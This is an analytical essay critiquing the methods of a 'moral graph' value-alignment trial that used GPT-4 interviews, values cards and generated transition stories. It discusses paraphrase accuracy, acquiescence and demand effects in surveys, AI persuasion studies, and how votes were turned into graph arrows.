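People don't always state their own views well. The writers in the study by Röttger and colleagues had already finished a paragraph of their own, so they probably didn't prefer the model's version for convenience, and readers also found the model's version clearer. Many people who struggle to explain a moral conviction would still recognise a good explanation of it. The model also distorted views less when it had more information. The average shift on the 100-point scales was about 10 points when the model saw only a rating or bullet points, and 5 or 6 when it saw a full paragraph. A values interview supplies more than a rating, so its cards may be more faithful than the worst of these results suggest.

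Participants can also correct a paraphrase, which they can't do with a researcher's private interpretation of their survey answers. But in the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people were more likely to correct an answer when they held the original opinion firmly. Participants will probably object to a card that flatly contradicts a deep conviction, but they may not object to one that leaves out an exception or makes their claim slightly stronger.

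A further experiment by Röttger and colleagues gives a more serious reason to doubt that approval shows a paraphrase is accurate. They generated several versions of each paragraph and used a trained model to choose the one it predicted would stay closest to the writer's stance. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version to their own fell from 59% to 49%. The more faithful versions also seemed less clear and less confident, which probably explains the drop. People had been approving the text partly because it made them sound better, so a developer who maximises approval may end up with less accurate paraphrases.

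### Mixing in the wrong cards

Researchers could find out how many participants would approve a wrong card by showing each of them their own card mixed with others, before they have seen or approved any. The same model should write all the cards, so that participants can't recognize their own by its style. The instructions should say that some cards are wrong, since Grassi and colleagues' participants were much better at identifying swaps once someone asked about them.

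| Wrong card | What it would mean if participants accepted it as often as their own |
|---|---|
| One written for a stranger who answered another scenario | The cards are too general to identify anyone's view, or people share very general values |
| One written for a stranger who took the opposite side in the same scenario | The two share a value, or the card leaves out what divides them |
| One written from the participant's own transcript after researchers removed an exception | Approval gives no assurance that exceptions survive |
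| One written from the participant's own transcript after researchers reversed a central reason | Approval gives almost no information about the card |

Cards written for strangers can't by themselves settle whether people notice rewording. If people do share values across political lines, they should accept one another's cards, and the institute would be right to count that in its favour. The altered transcripts avoid this problem because the researchers know that the card conflicts with something the participant said.

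Participants would judge each card separately, answering yes or no to whether it states what they told the interviewer. Let H be the share of correct cards they accept and F the share of wrong cards they accept. Psychologists combine the two in a measure of sensitivity,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who accepts both kinds equally often scores 0, however often they say yes. Grassi and colleagues' participants averaged about 2.7 when they picked out the swapped photographs. If participants accepted 95% of their own cards and 20% of the altered ones, they would score about 2.5, and their approval would be good evidence that a card was right. If they accepted 95% and 90%, they would score under 0.4. The approval figure that the researchers published would be 95% in both cases.

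## How participants are asked which value is wiser

Once participants in the moral-graph trial had a values card, they read three short stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. The researchers based every arrow in the moral graph on these answers, so the agreement they report depends on what participants meant when they said someone had become wiser.

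### What "wiser" means in the trial

Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This might be because A clarified what was really important about B, or because A balanced B adequately with other values.

Suppose Nadia manages a small team. When giving feedback, she used to go by kindness, and she softened every criticism until nobody could tell what to fix. Now she goes by whether the person can use her feedback. She had been kind because she wanted her staff to do well and not feel humiliated. Her new value serves both aims, since humiliated people rarely take advice, so she no longer has to consider kindness separately. By the researchers' definition, her new value is wiser when she gives feedback, though perhaps not when someone on her team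 has just lost a parent.

The idea of clarifying comes from Charles Taylor, who speaks of an "epistemic gain" when someone's new view corrects an error or omission in the old one. The idea of balancing comes from Ruth Chang. When honesty and tact conflict, for example, a "more comprehensive value" covers both and shows which should take priority in that case. Neither idea requires a supreme moral principle or a theory of what is ultimately good, because we can call a change a gain by comparing the person's earlier and later views.

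Some changes in values are neither gains nor losses. If Nadia had dropped kindness because head office wanted faster results, she would have started caring about something else even though kindness still mattered as much. Klingefjord and colleagues call this a shift in focus, and their example from the parenting case is a move from igniting a child's curiosity to fostering a healthy family environment. They write that participants agreed neither value was better, but they report no votes on that pair, so it is unclear whether voters rejected the move or the software never offered it.

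The definition describes someone who has learned to choose by the new value. The Meaning Alignment Institute originally planned to follow this closely by asking participants whether another value was more comprehensive than their own. In the trial, participants judged a fictional person instead. This is easier because they don't have to concede that their own value falls short, but participants who have never lived by either value must rely mostly on the story.

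The closest thing to a first-person check came at the end, when participants saw their own card beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. 89% agreed that their card was in a fair position. In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues describe this as people endorsing the wiser value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because people can accept that their card's position is fair and still prefer their own value.

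### From two cards to a story

The software wrote stories in the background throughout the trial. It first prompted GPT-4 to group cards that might be better or worse versions of each other. For a pair of cards, GPT-4 then wrote notes on what both values were really about, what the person had clarified about the old value, and how each item on the old card had changed. It turned these notes into a first-person story. Each participant saw the three stories closest in theme to their own card, with the two cards alongside each story.

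Klingefjord and colleagues publish one example in full, for the context "When motivation is an issue". The old card, "Inspiring Discipline", lists examples of discipline, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined actions. The new card, "Igniting Curiosity", lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions.

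| Question in the chain of prompts | GPT-4's answer, in short |
|---|---|
| What were both values really about? | A sense of achievement and personal growth |
| What did the person clarify about the first value? | Curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone |
| How did "examples of discipline" change? | Curious people can be inspiring examples too, and often achieve great things |
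| How did "strategies for instilling discipline" change? | The person now guides others towards their passions |
| How did "sense of achievement" change? | Following one's curiosity can be more fulfilling than sticking to a routine |

In the finished story, the narrator used to believe that discipline was the key to success and stuck to routines, but often felt "exhausted and uninspired". Then a friend brought up their shared interest in astronomy. The narrator became excited and happily spent hours on research, with "no need for discipline or force". The narrator concludes that curiosity is a more enjoyable and sustainable path to personal growth.

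The story has no parent or child in it, only an adult who enjoys reading about astronomy, so we can learn little from it about how to get a child through work that bores him. The boy in the parenting question, who spends all his time at his computer, may well be curious already, just not about his homework.

GPT-4's notes also fall short of the definition, which requires that someone guided by curiosity no longer needs discipline. If curiosity is a stronger drive than discipline *alone*, having both might be best. The claim that discipline is no longer needed appears only in the story, where it is about a hobby.

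The two cards are not equally well written either. Three of the four lines on the discipline card mostly repeat the word "discipline", while the curiosity card gives a sign to look for, the moment when someone's eyes light up. A parent who cares about discipline might watch for small jobs that a child finishes even when he is bored, or for promises he keeps when nobody is checking. A discipline card with those lines would have been harder to reject, so some participants may have voted for curiosity because its card was better written.

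### What a yes can mean

The two accounts of the trial differ on how participants could answer. Klingefjord and colleagues list the options as yes, no and not sure. A footnote in *OpenAI x DFT* lists four: the change made the person wiser, it made them less wise, it was an unrelated or parallel concern, or the voter was unsure. The institute has released its code and data, so counting the recorded answers by type should show which list participants saw.

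A voter who answers no may think that the narrator has become less wise, or that the narrator has simply taken up a different interest. The longer list separates these two opinions. It also reminds voters that a change can be for the worse, which the question "Has this person become wiser?" does not.

A yes is ambiguous under either list. One voter might say yes to the astronomy story because he believes a curious child needs no pushing, which is roughly what the definition requires. Another might say yes because the narrator was exhausted and is now happy, although he would still make a ten-year-old finish his homework first. A third might accept the narrator's report of having learned something because she sees no reason to contradict people about their own lives. Others may say yes out of habit. All of these votes count as agreement that curiosity is wiser than discipline when motivation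 is an issue.

*OpenAI x DFT* describes the question as a proxy for whether the new value is more comprehensive. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a story can't guarantee voters will use "wiser" in the intended sense, but they think it makes this more likely. They consider the comparison difficult, but found that participants could make it when they were given a story.

But voters learn what "wiser" means from the same story that makes the case for one value, so we can't tell whether a yes came from the definition or from that case. Researchers could separate the two by teaching the definition with a story on another subject, such as Nadia's, and then showing the discipline and curiosity cards without a story. If most people still chose curiosity, their choice would not be due to the astronomy story.

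There is still a good argument for giving voters a story, because a vote on two cards alone might record little more than first impressions. Members of a citizens' assembly hear one another's reasons before they vote, and Klingefjord and colleagues wanted their participants to have something similar. Afterwards, 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values. However, they read only the case for the change, while assembly members can usually hear a case against the proposal too.

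### A story for the opposite move

Klingefjord and colleagues write that participants "overwhelmingly converge on the directionality of these transitions". Testing that properly would have required offering voters both directions, but neither account of the trial describes showing a pair in reverse. *OpenAI x DFT* gives the only hint that this happened. It mentions that the team dropped "2 bidirectional edges" out of a possible 71 because voters disagreed about which value was wiser. Those two pairs may have had a story in each direction, or some voters may have chosen the "less wise" option from the longer list.

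A story for the opposite move is easy to write. Suppose the narrator used to follow whatever excited him. He took up astronomy in March and Italian in May, but by autumn he had stopped using his telescope and knew only forty words of Italian. Then a friend who plays the cello tells him that she practises scales every morning, mostly without enjoying it, and that this is why she can play the music she loves. He starts setting aside half an hour a day for the telescope. By spring he can find his way around the sky, and he is more curious than ever because he knows enough to ask good questions.

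This story serves the same shared good that GPT-4 identified, achievement and personal growth, and it clarifies something about curiosity just as the original clarifies something about discipline. GPT-4 first identifies what two values have in common, but that can't show which is wiser.

Many readers would probably say that this narrator has become wiser too. The two judgments are consistent, since one person may need less discipline and another more. But the arrow from discipline to curiosity would then depend on which story GPT-4 happened to write.

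The institute describes this danger in *OpenAI x DFT*, though for a later stage of the project, in which it considers letting a superintelligent AI propose new values for people to check. It would allow this only if the AI could not produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions between values. The condition applies equally to the stories GPT-4 had already written, and a batch of stories with the transitions reversed would test whether GPT-4 meets it.

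Klingefjord and colleagues point out that the finished graph was coherent, with only one small loop. If voters had answered at random, or had disagreed a lot about direction, we would expect more loops. But GPT-4 chose which value each story presented as wiser. If it consistently favours curiosity over discipline and conscience over obedience, even voters who said yes to everything would produce a graph with hardly any loops, and its coherence would come from GPT-4.

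The team lists model bias among the limitations and suggests that real stories from participants' interviews might one day replace the generated ones. The woman in the published abortion interview, for example, described giving up her pro-choice views. The winning card in her part of the moral graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their own conscience. She said she had matured in her faith, which fits the card's title, but she had moved from her own concerns towards scripture, and a voter who read her story might have drawn the arrow that way too. Other participants will have moved away from religion and felt wiser for it, so a collection of real stories would include changes in both directions without anyone planning it.

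### How easily a machine can move a moral judgement

Two experiments from 2026 bear on how far a convincing text can sway people, though neither used transition stories.

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, researchers at the University of Hong Kong tested 53 people with an average age of 23. Participants rated eight acts from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does poor work and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler. After each rating, participants spoke with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot tried to change the rating. The researchers prompted it to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For ratings of exactly 5, the direction was random. The other four conversations were about neutral topics,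 such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

All 47 people who answered again after two weeks had given high ratings that the chatbot tried to lower, and 26 of them had also given low ratings that it tried to raise. These are the average ratings for those 26 people, with the distance between the first two rows worked out from them:

| | Before | Right after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
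| Acts the chatbot argued down | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Acts the chatbot argued up | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Distance between the two | 4.30 | 2.66 | 2.30 |
| Acts followed by neutral chat | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Among all 47, the ratings that the chatbot argued should be lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and were 6.81 two weeks later. The conversations had a weaker and less consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the person.

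Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle when people rate the same thing twice, even without persuasion. The neutral conversations can't rule this out, because high and low ratings could drift in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. The researchers report that further analyses excluded this explanation. The neutral conversations also didn't discuss the act in question, so part of the change may have come from thinking about it for five minutes.

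Participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the neutral one. The researchers conclude from this that participants were unaware of its influence, but the evidence is indirect, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them without finding it especially convincing.

A transition story is shorter than these conversations and doesn't respond to the reader's objections, and the reader is judging somebody else. We therefore can't use the size of the Hong Kong effects to estimate the effect in the trial. In both cases, though, the researchers had instructed a model to make one direction look right.

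Conversations also mix social pressure with argument. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) partly separated the two. The researchers gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without any influence. A second group answered on a video call after hearing actors, posing as fellow participants, all give the same scripted answer. Two more groups heard the answer from a recorded robotic voice that they believed was an AI. For one of these groups, the voice added a sentence or two of philosophical justification. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, the scripted answer went against generally accepted moral norms.

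The researchers measured conformity with an index on which a lower score means more conformity. The group with the actors scored 1.12 and the group that heard the AI's reasons scored 1.23, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group that heard only the AI's answers scored 1.56. Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the group with the actors, 56% of the spoken answers differed from the written ones. In the group that heard the AI's reasons, only 2.6% did, which suggests that people who went along with the AI meant what they said. In an interview afterwards, one of them recalled considering an option "categorically wrong" until the AI pointed out that the situation was ambiguous.

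Venerina and colleagues' description of the index is confusing, because they write that its reference answers came from the control group, but someone who moved closer to those answers would be resisting the script. They also had no group in which a human gave the same reasons, so the effect may have little to do with AI. For a transition story, it hardly matters whether readers respond to the machine or to its reasons. The researchers chose answers that most people reject and then attached a principle to them. If their main result is right, a sentence or two of justification made those answers about as influential as a unanimous group. A reader's agreement with a well-phrased reason would then be weak evidence that the conclusion is good.

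### Why a pull towards the middle looks like convergence

Suppose Yusuf rates the manager's favouritism at 8 and Helen rates it at 3. The Hong Kong prompt has the chatbot argue against whichever side of the scale a person is on, and contains no position on favouritism itself. The chatbot might tell Yusuf that loyalty to family is understandable, and tell Helen that the colleagues who missed the promotion deserved better. If Yusuf then says 7 and Helen says 4, someone who saw only the ratings might wrongly conclude that five minutes of reflection had brought them closer to a shared view.

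The arithmetic is simple. If each rating *x* moves a fraction *k* of the way towards some point *m*, the new rating is

*x* + *k*(*m* − *x*),

and the distance between any two people shrinks to (1 − *k*) times what it was. In the Hong Kong figures, the distance after two weeks was 53% of the original, as if *k* were a little under a half. The point *m* has no effect on how much the distance shrinks. People would draw together just as quickly around a foolish view as around a wise one, so the narrowing by itself can't tell us which they are approaching.

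Transition stories could have a similar effect. The institute's most striking examples of agreement are third values that both sides judge wiser than their own. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the researchers searched their data for cases in which a Republican had voted for value A and a Democrat for value B, and each had then judged value C wiser than the value they voted for. Each had read a story that led from that value to C. Because the definition of "wiser" includes balancing a value with other important ones, GPT-4 was partly searching for values that lie between the two sides. The software also chose each participant's stories by how close they were to that participant's own card. Both people could therefore read a case for moving from their own value to the same third one.

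Nothing suggests that GPT-4 knew anyone's party, and C may be the wiser value, but the votes alone can't settle whether it is. To test this, researchers could give the Republican an equally well-written story that leads from C back to A, and the Democrat one that leads from C back to B. These stories should be easy to accept because they would support what each reader already believed. If both readers still answered no, GPT-4's writing would be a poor explanation for their agreement on C.

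## Answering yes by habit and guessing what the researcher wants

A voter who says that the narrator of a transition story became wiser may not have compared the two values. Some people say yes to almost any question on which they have no firm view. Others say what they think the researcher hopes to hear. Both kinds of answer would raise the agreement in the moral-graph trial, in both the votes on wiser values and the survey at the end.

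### How many people say yes anyway

Survey researchers measure acquiescence by splitting a sample at random and asking each half a different form of the same question. In 1974, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American opinion, asked half their respondents whether they agreed that "most men are better suited emotionally for politics than are most women". The other half were asked whether men were better suited, women were better suited or both were equally suited. In the first group 47.0% agreed, while in the second only 33.1% chose men. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described the experiment in a 1981 book, and *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reported a repeat from 1982. Attitudes had changed by then, and the figures had fallen to 37.7% and 24.4%, but the agree/disagree form still added 13 points.

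Habit may not explain the whole gap, because the second form also reminds people that the sexes might be equally suited. Reversing a statement gives a cleaner measure. The political scientists Hill and Roberts did this for 53 questions in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected 2025). If nobody acquiesced, as many people would accept a statement as reject its opposite. On all but one of the questions, more people accepted the statement than rejected its opposite. Most of the questions were about facts and conspiracy theories, but one was close to a moral judgement. On that question, 80% of Americans agreed that presidential candidates should accept the result when they narrowly lose, but only 52% rejected the opposite statement, that candidates need not accept it.

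Some of this comes from people who barely read the questions. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026) noticed in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* that the survey company had recorded the education of 14 of Hill and Roberts's respondents as −3105. Without those 14, people with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce the most, the opposite of what decades of research had found. In the 1982 General Social Survey, for instance, the agree/disagree form added 22 points among people with less than twelve years of schooling and only 4 among those with more than twelve. Hill and Roberts accepted the correction, and their main results still held.

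Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 on the original platform, Lucid, and on a higher-quality panel. On Lucid, the wording shifted answers by about 12 points, compared with 15 in the original data, and the odd result for postgraduates reappeared. On the better panel, the shift was 5 points and had no link to education. Careless and dishonest respondents had apparently produced the pattern. It was weaker but still present among Lucid respondents who passed every attention check.

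A researcher can shift answers much more by including a reason in the statement. The polling company YouGov randomly split a British sample into three equal groups and asked them different questions about the European Convention on Human Rights.

| Question | For leaving | For staying |
|---|---|---|
| Should the UK withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% |
| Agree or disagree: the UK should leave so that it can better control who enters the country | 38% | 41% |
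| Agree or disagree: the UK should stay so that everyone has strict legal protection of their rights | 21% | 61% |

The leading statements mainly swayed people who had no opinion. On the neutral question, 32% had no answer, compared with about 20% on each of the other two. Staying was still ahead when the statement gave a reason to leave, but by only three points. Researchers who reverse a transition story should hope for roughly the same result, where the majority shrinks but doesn't change sides.

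In a separate YouGov experiment, which used statements that gave no reason to agree, the agree/disagree format added only 5 to 7 points. When asked about British help for Ukraine, 17% chose "too little", while 22% or 24%, depending on the wording, agreed that the government was not doing enough. People also have firmer views about Ukraine, so the topic may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. The moral-graph trial was closer to the first experiment, because voters had just read a whole story in favour of the change, and few people have a settled opinion on whether a stranger who swaps discipline for curiosity has become wiser.

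### When both directions win a majority

A simple model shows what acquiescence can do to a vote. Let *t* be the share of voters who really judge that a change made someone wiser, and let *a* be the share of everyone else who say yes anyway. Then

observed yes = *t* + *a*(1 − *t*).

Suppose 40% of voters think someone who moved from discipline to curiosity became wiser, and half of the rest say yes anyway. The researchers would see 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70, or 70% yes. Suppose also that only 10% of a similar group think someone who moved from curiosity to discipline became wiser, and half of the rest again say yes. The result would be 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55, or 55% yes. Both directions would win a majority, but a team that asked only one of the questions would report a clear result and see no sign of a problem in its own figures.

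The two figures add up to 125%, so if the groups are alike, at least a quarter of people would say yes to both changes. Some of them might mean both answers, but then their votes would be about the two people in the stories and would not rank one value above the other.

Half is a very high value for *a*. If everyone really holds either a view or its opposite, the share who accept the statement is *t* + *a*(1 − *t*), the share who reject its opposite is *t*(1 − *a*), and the difference is *a*. The reversal experiments therefore suggest values of roughly 0.05 on the better panel, up to 0.15 in the Lucid data, and 0.28 for the question about election losers. For a vote with 70% yes, these values would mean that 68%, 65% or 58% of voters really made the judgement. To turn a minority into a 70% vote, *a* would have to be above 0.4.

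Habit alone therefore probably can't explain large majorities in the moral graph. The interview may also have kept *a* low, because someone who wasn't reading the questions would have had trouble finishing it. But the story also pushes voters toward yes. A voter with no opinion is more likely to say yes after reading a good reason for it, and reversal experiments on statements without a story don't measure that effect.

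Cruz and colleagues recommend showing people both versions of a statement and asking which is more likely to be true, or at least randomizing which version each person sees. For the moral graph, voters could see both cards and choose the wiser one for the situation, or say that neither is wiser. Adding "not sure" to a yes/no question isn't enough, since on the better panel the wording made the most difference when respondents had that option.

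A more specific alternative to giving an opinion may work better. When interviewers asked in 1974 whether local courts were too harsh on criminals or not harsh enough, 7% said they didn't know. When the question also offered not having enough information as an answer, 29% chose it, and the share who answered "not harshly enough" fell from 78% to 60%. The balance among people who still gave an opinion hardly changed. If voters in the moral-graph trial really could call a change an unrelated or parallel concern, some who would otherwise have said yes probably chose that option, which would make the remaining yes votes more trustworthy.

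Asking people to choose can also avoid influencing what they believe later. *Do survey questions spread conspiracy beliefs* describes a panel survey in which people who had answered a standard question about a conspiracy theory became more likely to endorse it later, while those who had chosen between the theory and an ordinary explanation did not. If a vote on a transition story has a similar effect to the standard question, asking the same voters again a few weeks later could confirm a judgement that the first vote had helped to create, so any follow-up would also need some new voters.

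### Wanting to help the researcher

People can acquiesce without thinking about who is asking, but a demand effect requires them to guess what the researcher wants. The classic account is Martin Orne's *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962). Orne wanted to find a task so pointless that people would refuse to continue. He gave participants a huge stack of sheets covered in sums and had them tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, yet they carried on for hours. Orne concluded that participants generally want the study to succeed, so they look for clues to its purpose and act on them.

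Later work suggests that guessing what the researcher wants often distorts answers only slightly. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth told one group of participants that they expected high answers and another that they expected low ones. As long as these hints influence participants more than their own guesses about what the researchers want, the undistorted answer lies between those of the two groups. In 11 standard tasks, mild hints produced ranges that averaged only 0.13 standard deviations. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and found that telling some of them what the researchers hoped to find didn't change the results. Even paying people to answer as the researchers expected had no consistent effect.

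Mummolo and Peterson's result is most reassuring for experiments that compare randomly assigned groups. If everyone is equally eager to please, the effect cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. The moral-graph trial had no second group voting on other stories, so any eagerness to please remains in its main result, which is a level of agreement.

Voters in the moral-graph trial could also easily guess the purpose of the vote. In a typical survey experiment, people see one version of a text and don't know what the other group is reading. In this trial, voters could see that a transition story was about somebody learning something, even if they knew nothing about theories of convergence.

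Participants also seem to have wanted to help. The chatbot opened with "Everyone's input helps!" and, in the published interview, ended by calling the participant's input invaluable. Comments that the institute printed in *OpenAI x DFT* include "I'm happy to help improve ChatGPT" and "I'm honored to be part of this process." The institute chose which comments to print, so they may not be typical, but these participants sound a lot like the volunteers Orne described.

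De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth's method would suit this trial. Before the vote, the researchers would tell half the participants that they expect most people to find the narrator wiser, and the other half that they expect most people not to. If 75% of the first half and 70% of the second said yes, a wish to please could not explain much of the agreement. If the figures were 85% and 45%, we could learn little about the values from the published votes.

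### Telling a chatbot the truth

People also adjust their answers to look good, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. A parent who cares a lot about being obeyed might tell an interviewer that she cares about her son's growth, even if she has no wish to help the study.

People may be more honest with a machine than with a person. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk about their health with an animated interviewer. Participants who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things, and less concerned with the impression they made, than those who believed a person did. The published abortion interview fits this, since the participant might not have told a human interviewer that she would once have had an abortion herself. She also objected to her card, which suggests that she wasn't trying to please.

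But the animated interviewer from 2014 was much simpler than GPT-4, and admitting to something isn't quite the same as describing one's values. GPT-4 thanked participants, repeated their views in warmer words and asked what good thing their rule was meant to protect. Few people would answer that question with "being obeyed". People might therefore tell a chatbot franker stories but still idealize their values, which are most of what the cards contain.

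Politeness towards the machine is probably a smaller worry. In the Russian experiment on moral dilemmas, people who had agreed with an AI's reasons nearly always gave the same answer on a private form. To separate these influences, researchers could ask three random groups the same interview questions, with one group talking to a chatbot, one typing to a person and one filling in a plain form. If the parents who used the form mentioned obedience much more often, the conversation would be discouraging parents from mentioning less flattering values.

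### The survey at the end of the trial

The institute's most quoted figures come from the survey participants took after voting. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% felt well represented by the process. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, 71% said that it clarified their thinking and 75% that they gained respect for others. These answers don't measure agreement about values, since people can feel well represented and think better of their opponents without agreeing with them any more than before. But the researchers use the answers as evidence that the cards are accurate and the graph is legitimate.

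The team asked participants whether their values expressed what they cared about, whether they trusted the process to produce a wise version of ChatGPT, and whether they had gained respect for others. Neither account mentions a question about a bad outcome, such as feeling steered or misunderstood, so someone in the habit of agreeing would have given a favorable answer each time. A pair of opposed statements, such as "The card left out something important to me" and "The card expressed what I care about", would have shown how common that was.

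The rating scale may have added to this. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Tipping scales* describes research that compared agree/disagree answers with a scale on which people say how well a statement describes them, starting from "Completely". The second scale seemed to reduce acquiescence, partly because it let people express more degrees of agreement. The moral-graph team counted the top two ratings equally, so a participant who found the card more or less all right counted as much as one who found it exactly right.

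Under the same model as before, if 15% of the people who didn't really agree said yes anyway, the true share who felt well represented would be 87%, and the true share who found the process clarifying would be 66%. If half of those people said yes, the shares would be 78% and 42%. So even with heavy acquiescence, a large majority would still have felt represented, but those who found the process clarifying could be a minority.

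Some of the results suggest that people did read the questions. Republicans felt better represented than Democrats, found the process more clarifying and trusted it more, while Democrats gained more respect for other participants. If Republicans were simply more inclined to say yes, they should also have reported gaining more respect. The answers probably reflect, to some extent, what each side gained from the process, though we can't be sure of the overall level of agreement.

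Klingefjord and colleagues also argue that people with strong ideologies didn't feel the process was trying to convert them. A language model rated how ideological each participant's first message was, and these ratings were unrelated to how well participants later said their values had been expressed. We would expect this if the interviewer found the values behind people's slogans, but also if a friendly conversation raised everyone's ratings by the same amount. Almost nine in ten participants gave one of the top two ratings, so there wasn't much variation for ideology to explain.

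The institute reads the result on respect too broadly. The summary of *OpenAI x DFT* says that participants gained respect for people "across the political divide". Further down, the report says the question was about other participants, after seeing their values. The published cards have no party labels. A Democrat who admired a card about wise mentors may not have known that a Republican wrote it, so admiring it may not have changed the Democrat's view of Republicans.

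Participants had rated only the process and had never used a chatbot trained on the moral graph. In *OpenAI x DFT*, the institute itself predicts that approval will probably drop once such graphs have consequences that some people dislike.

### Two comparison groups on Polis

High ratings are easier to interpret alongside ratings of something else, so Klingefjord and colleagues ran two more studies on Polis. Each had 300 people, recruited as before to match the US population. One study repeated Anthropic's exercise, with the same request to help pick rules for a chatbot and the first 25 starting statements from that exercise. The other used the abortion question from their own trial, with the first 25 replies to their chatbot as starting statements. The moral-graph process scored higher than Polis on every relevant question.

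This comparison deals with acquiescence in the survey quite well. If the same share *a* of people say yes anyway in both groups, the observed difference between them is

(*t*₁ − *t*₂)(1 − *a*),

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the shares who really agree. This is smaller than the true difference, so a habit of saying yes would have hidden part of the moral graph's lead and could not have created it. Being pleased to help with ChatGPT, or used to filling in surveys for money, should also have affected both groups about equally. And because the second Polis study used the same abortion question with the same opening request, the lead over that group isn't simply due to asking about a girl's dilemma in place of general rules.

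Only the moral-graph participants had talked to an interviewer that listened, thanked them and wrote something flattering about them. This could have made them more eager to give good ratings, and comparing the groups can't remove this demand effect because it would be stronger in one of them. The moral-graph participants had also chosen from three topics, while everyone in the second Polis study was assigned abortion, and people tend to be more satisfied with a discussion they chose. The researchers used separate samples for the studies and do not report assigning people to them at random.

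The question about representation fits the moral graph better than the repeat of Anthropic's exercise. The moral-graph team asked whether the values that participants "submitted and voted for" expressed what they cared about, and everyone who finished an interview had submitted a value. If the repeat kept Anthropic's 30-vote minimum for adding a statement, many participants may have submitted nothing. Lower scores from them might only mean that they had fewer statements of their own to recognize.

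The two groups also read different accounts of other people's views. Polis participants read the replies that people had first typed, slogans included, while those in the moral-graph trial read only GPT-4's cards. It's easier to respect a stranger who wants to "help the user adhere to their religious beliefs" than one who says you would be committing murder. The institute would say that the interview is meant to have this effect, and it may well be a good way to get people to think better of one another. But we can't tell from the higher score whether participants respected what the other person believed or only GPT-4's version of it.

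A closer comparison group would talk to the same chatbot for just as long and get equally warm thanks, but then receive a card from somebody else's interview. The pleasant conversation would explain most of the 89.1% if 80% of this group also said they felt well represented, whereas the cards would explain most of it if only 30% did.

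## How votes become a moral graph

To draw the moral graph, the researchers turned voters' answers about the transition stories into arrows between values cards, then used the arrows to rank the cards. Both steps affect how much agreement the graph appears to show, because a few voters can decide where an arrow points and a card can rank first with very few votes.

### When answers become an arrow

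The team's two accounts of the trial give different rules for drawing an arrow. Klingefjord and colleagues require only that most voters judge one value wiser than the other in a given context. *OpenAI x DFT*, the earlier account, adds two conditions. The team discards an arrow if "a substantial minority" thinks the change went the other way, or if the answers have high entropy, meaning they are spread evenly over the options. With the four options in that account (wiser, less wise, an unrelated concern, unsure), entropy runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 2, when each option gets a quarter of the votes. The account gives no cut-off for either condition, and it mentions three tests but describes only these two.

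Suppose 15 people vote on a story. If nine say wiser and six say less wise, the earlier rule would probably reject the arrow despite the majority, because so many voters disagree about its direction. If eight say wiser, one says less wise, three see an unrelated concern and three are unsure, the rule would probably reject the arrow despite the majority here too, because the entropy is about 1.7.

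The counts also differ:

| | *OpenAI x DFT* | Klingefjord and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows | 71 candidates with enough votes | 100 in the final graph, between 85 cards |
| Contested | 2 dropped because voters disagreed about direction | About 4% of conflicts left out |
| Loops | No arrows where they would form a loop | One small loop, whose arrows the team ignored |

A looser rule alone can't explain how 71 candidates became 100 arrows, because 71 was the count before the tests. The team may have lowered the number of votes an arrow needed, counted the same two cards separately for each context, or included later votes. Neither account explains the difference, but recounting the released votes under both rules should.

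On either count, voters rarely disagreed enough about direction for the team to drop an arrow. But they voted only on changes that GPT-4 had proposed. The 85 cards can form 3,570 pairs, so 100 arrows cover less than 3% of them. The institute doesn't say how many candidates failed the entropy test. Unless many did, the final graph was nearly the same as the one GPT-4 had drawn before anyone voted.

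The sparse graph also makes the lack of loops less impressive. In a loop, voters judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C. Three arrows joining three cards in random directions would form a loop only a quarter of the time. Connecting 85 cards into one network without closing a ring takes 84 arrows, so 16 of the 100 arrows must close rings, or somewhat more if the graph is in separate pieces. Even arrows pointing at random would probably have produced only a handful of small loops.

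### The case for leaving out contested arrows

The institute says it handles disagreement in a deliberately conservative way. If the team drew an arrow after a vote of nine to six, a chatbot trained on the graph would follow the nine. Without an arrow, the graph doesn't rank the two values, and the chatbot can use its discretion. Yudkowsky proposed a similar precaution, that his AI should leave options open where people's wishes don't cohere.

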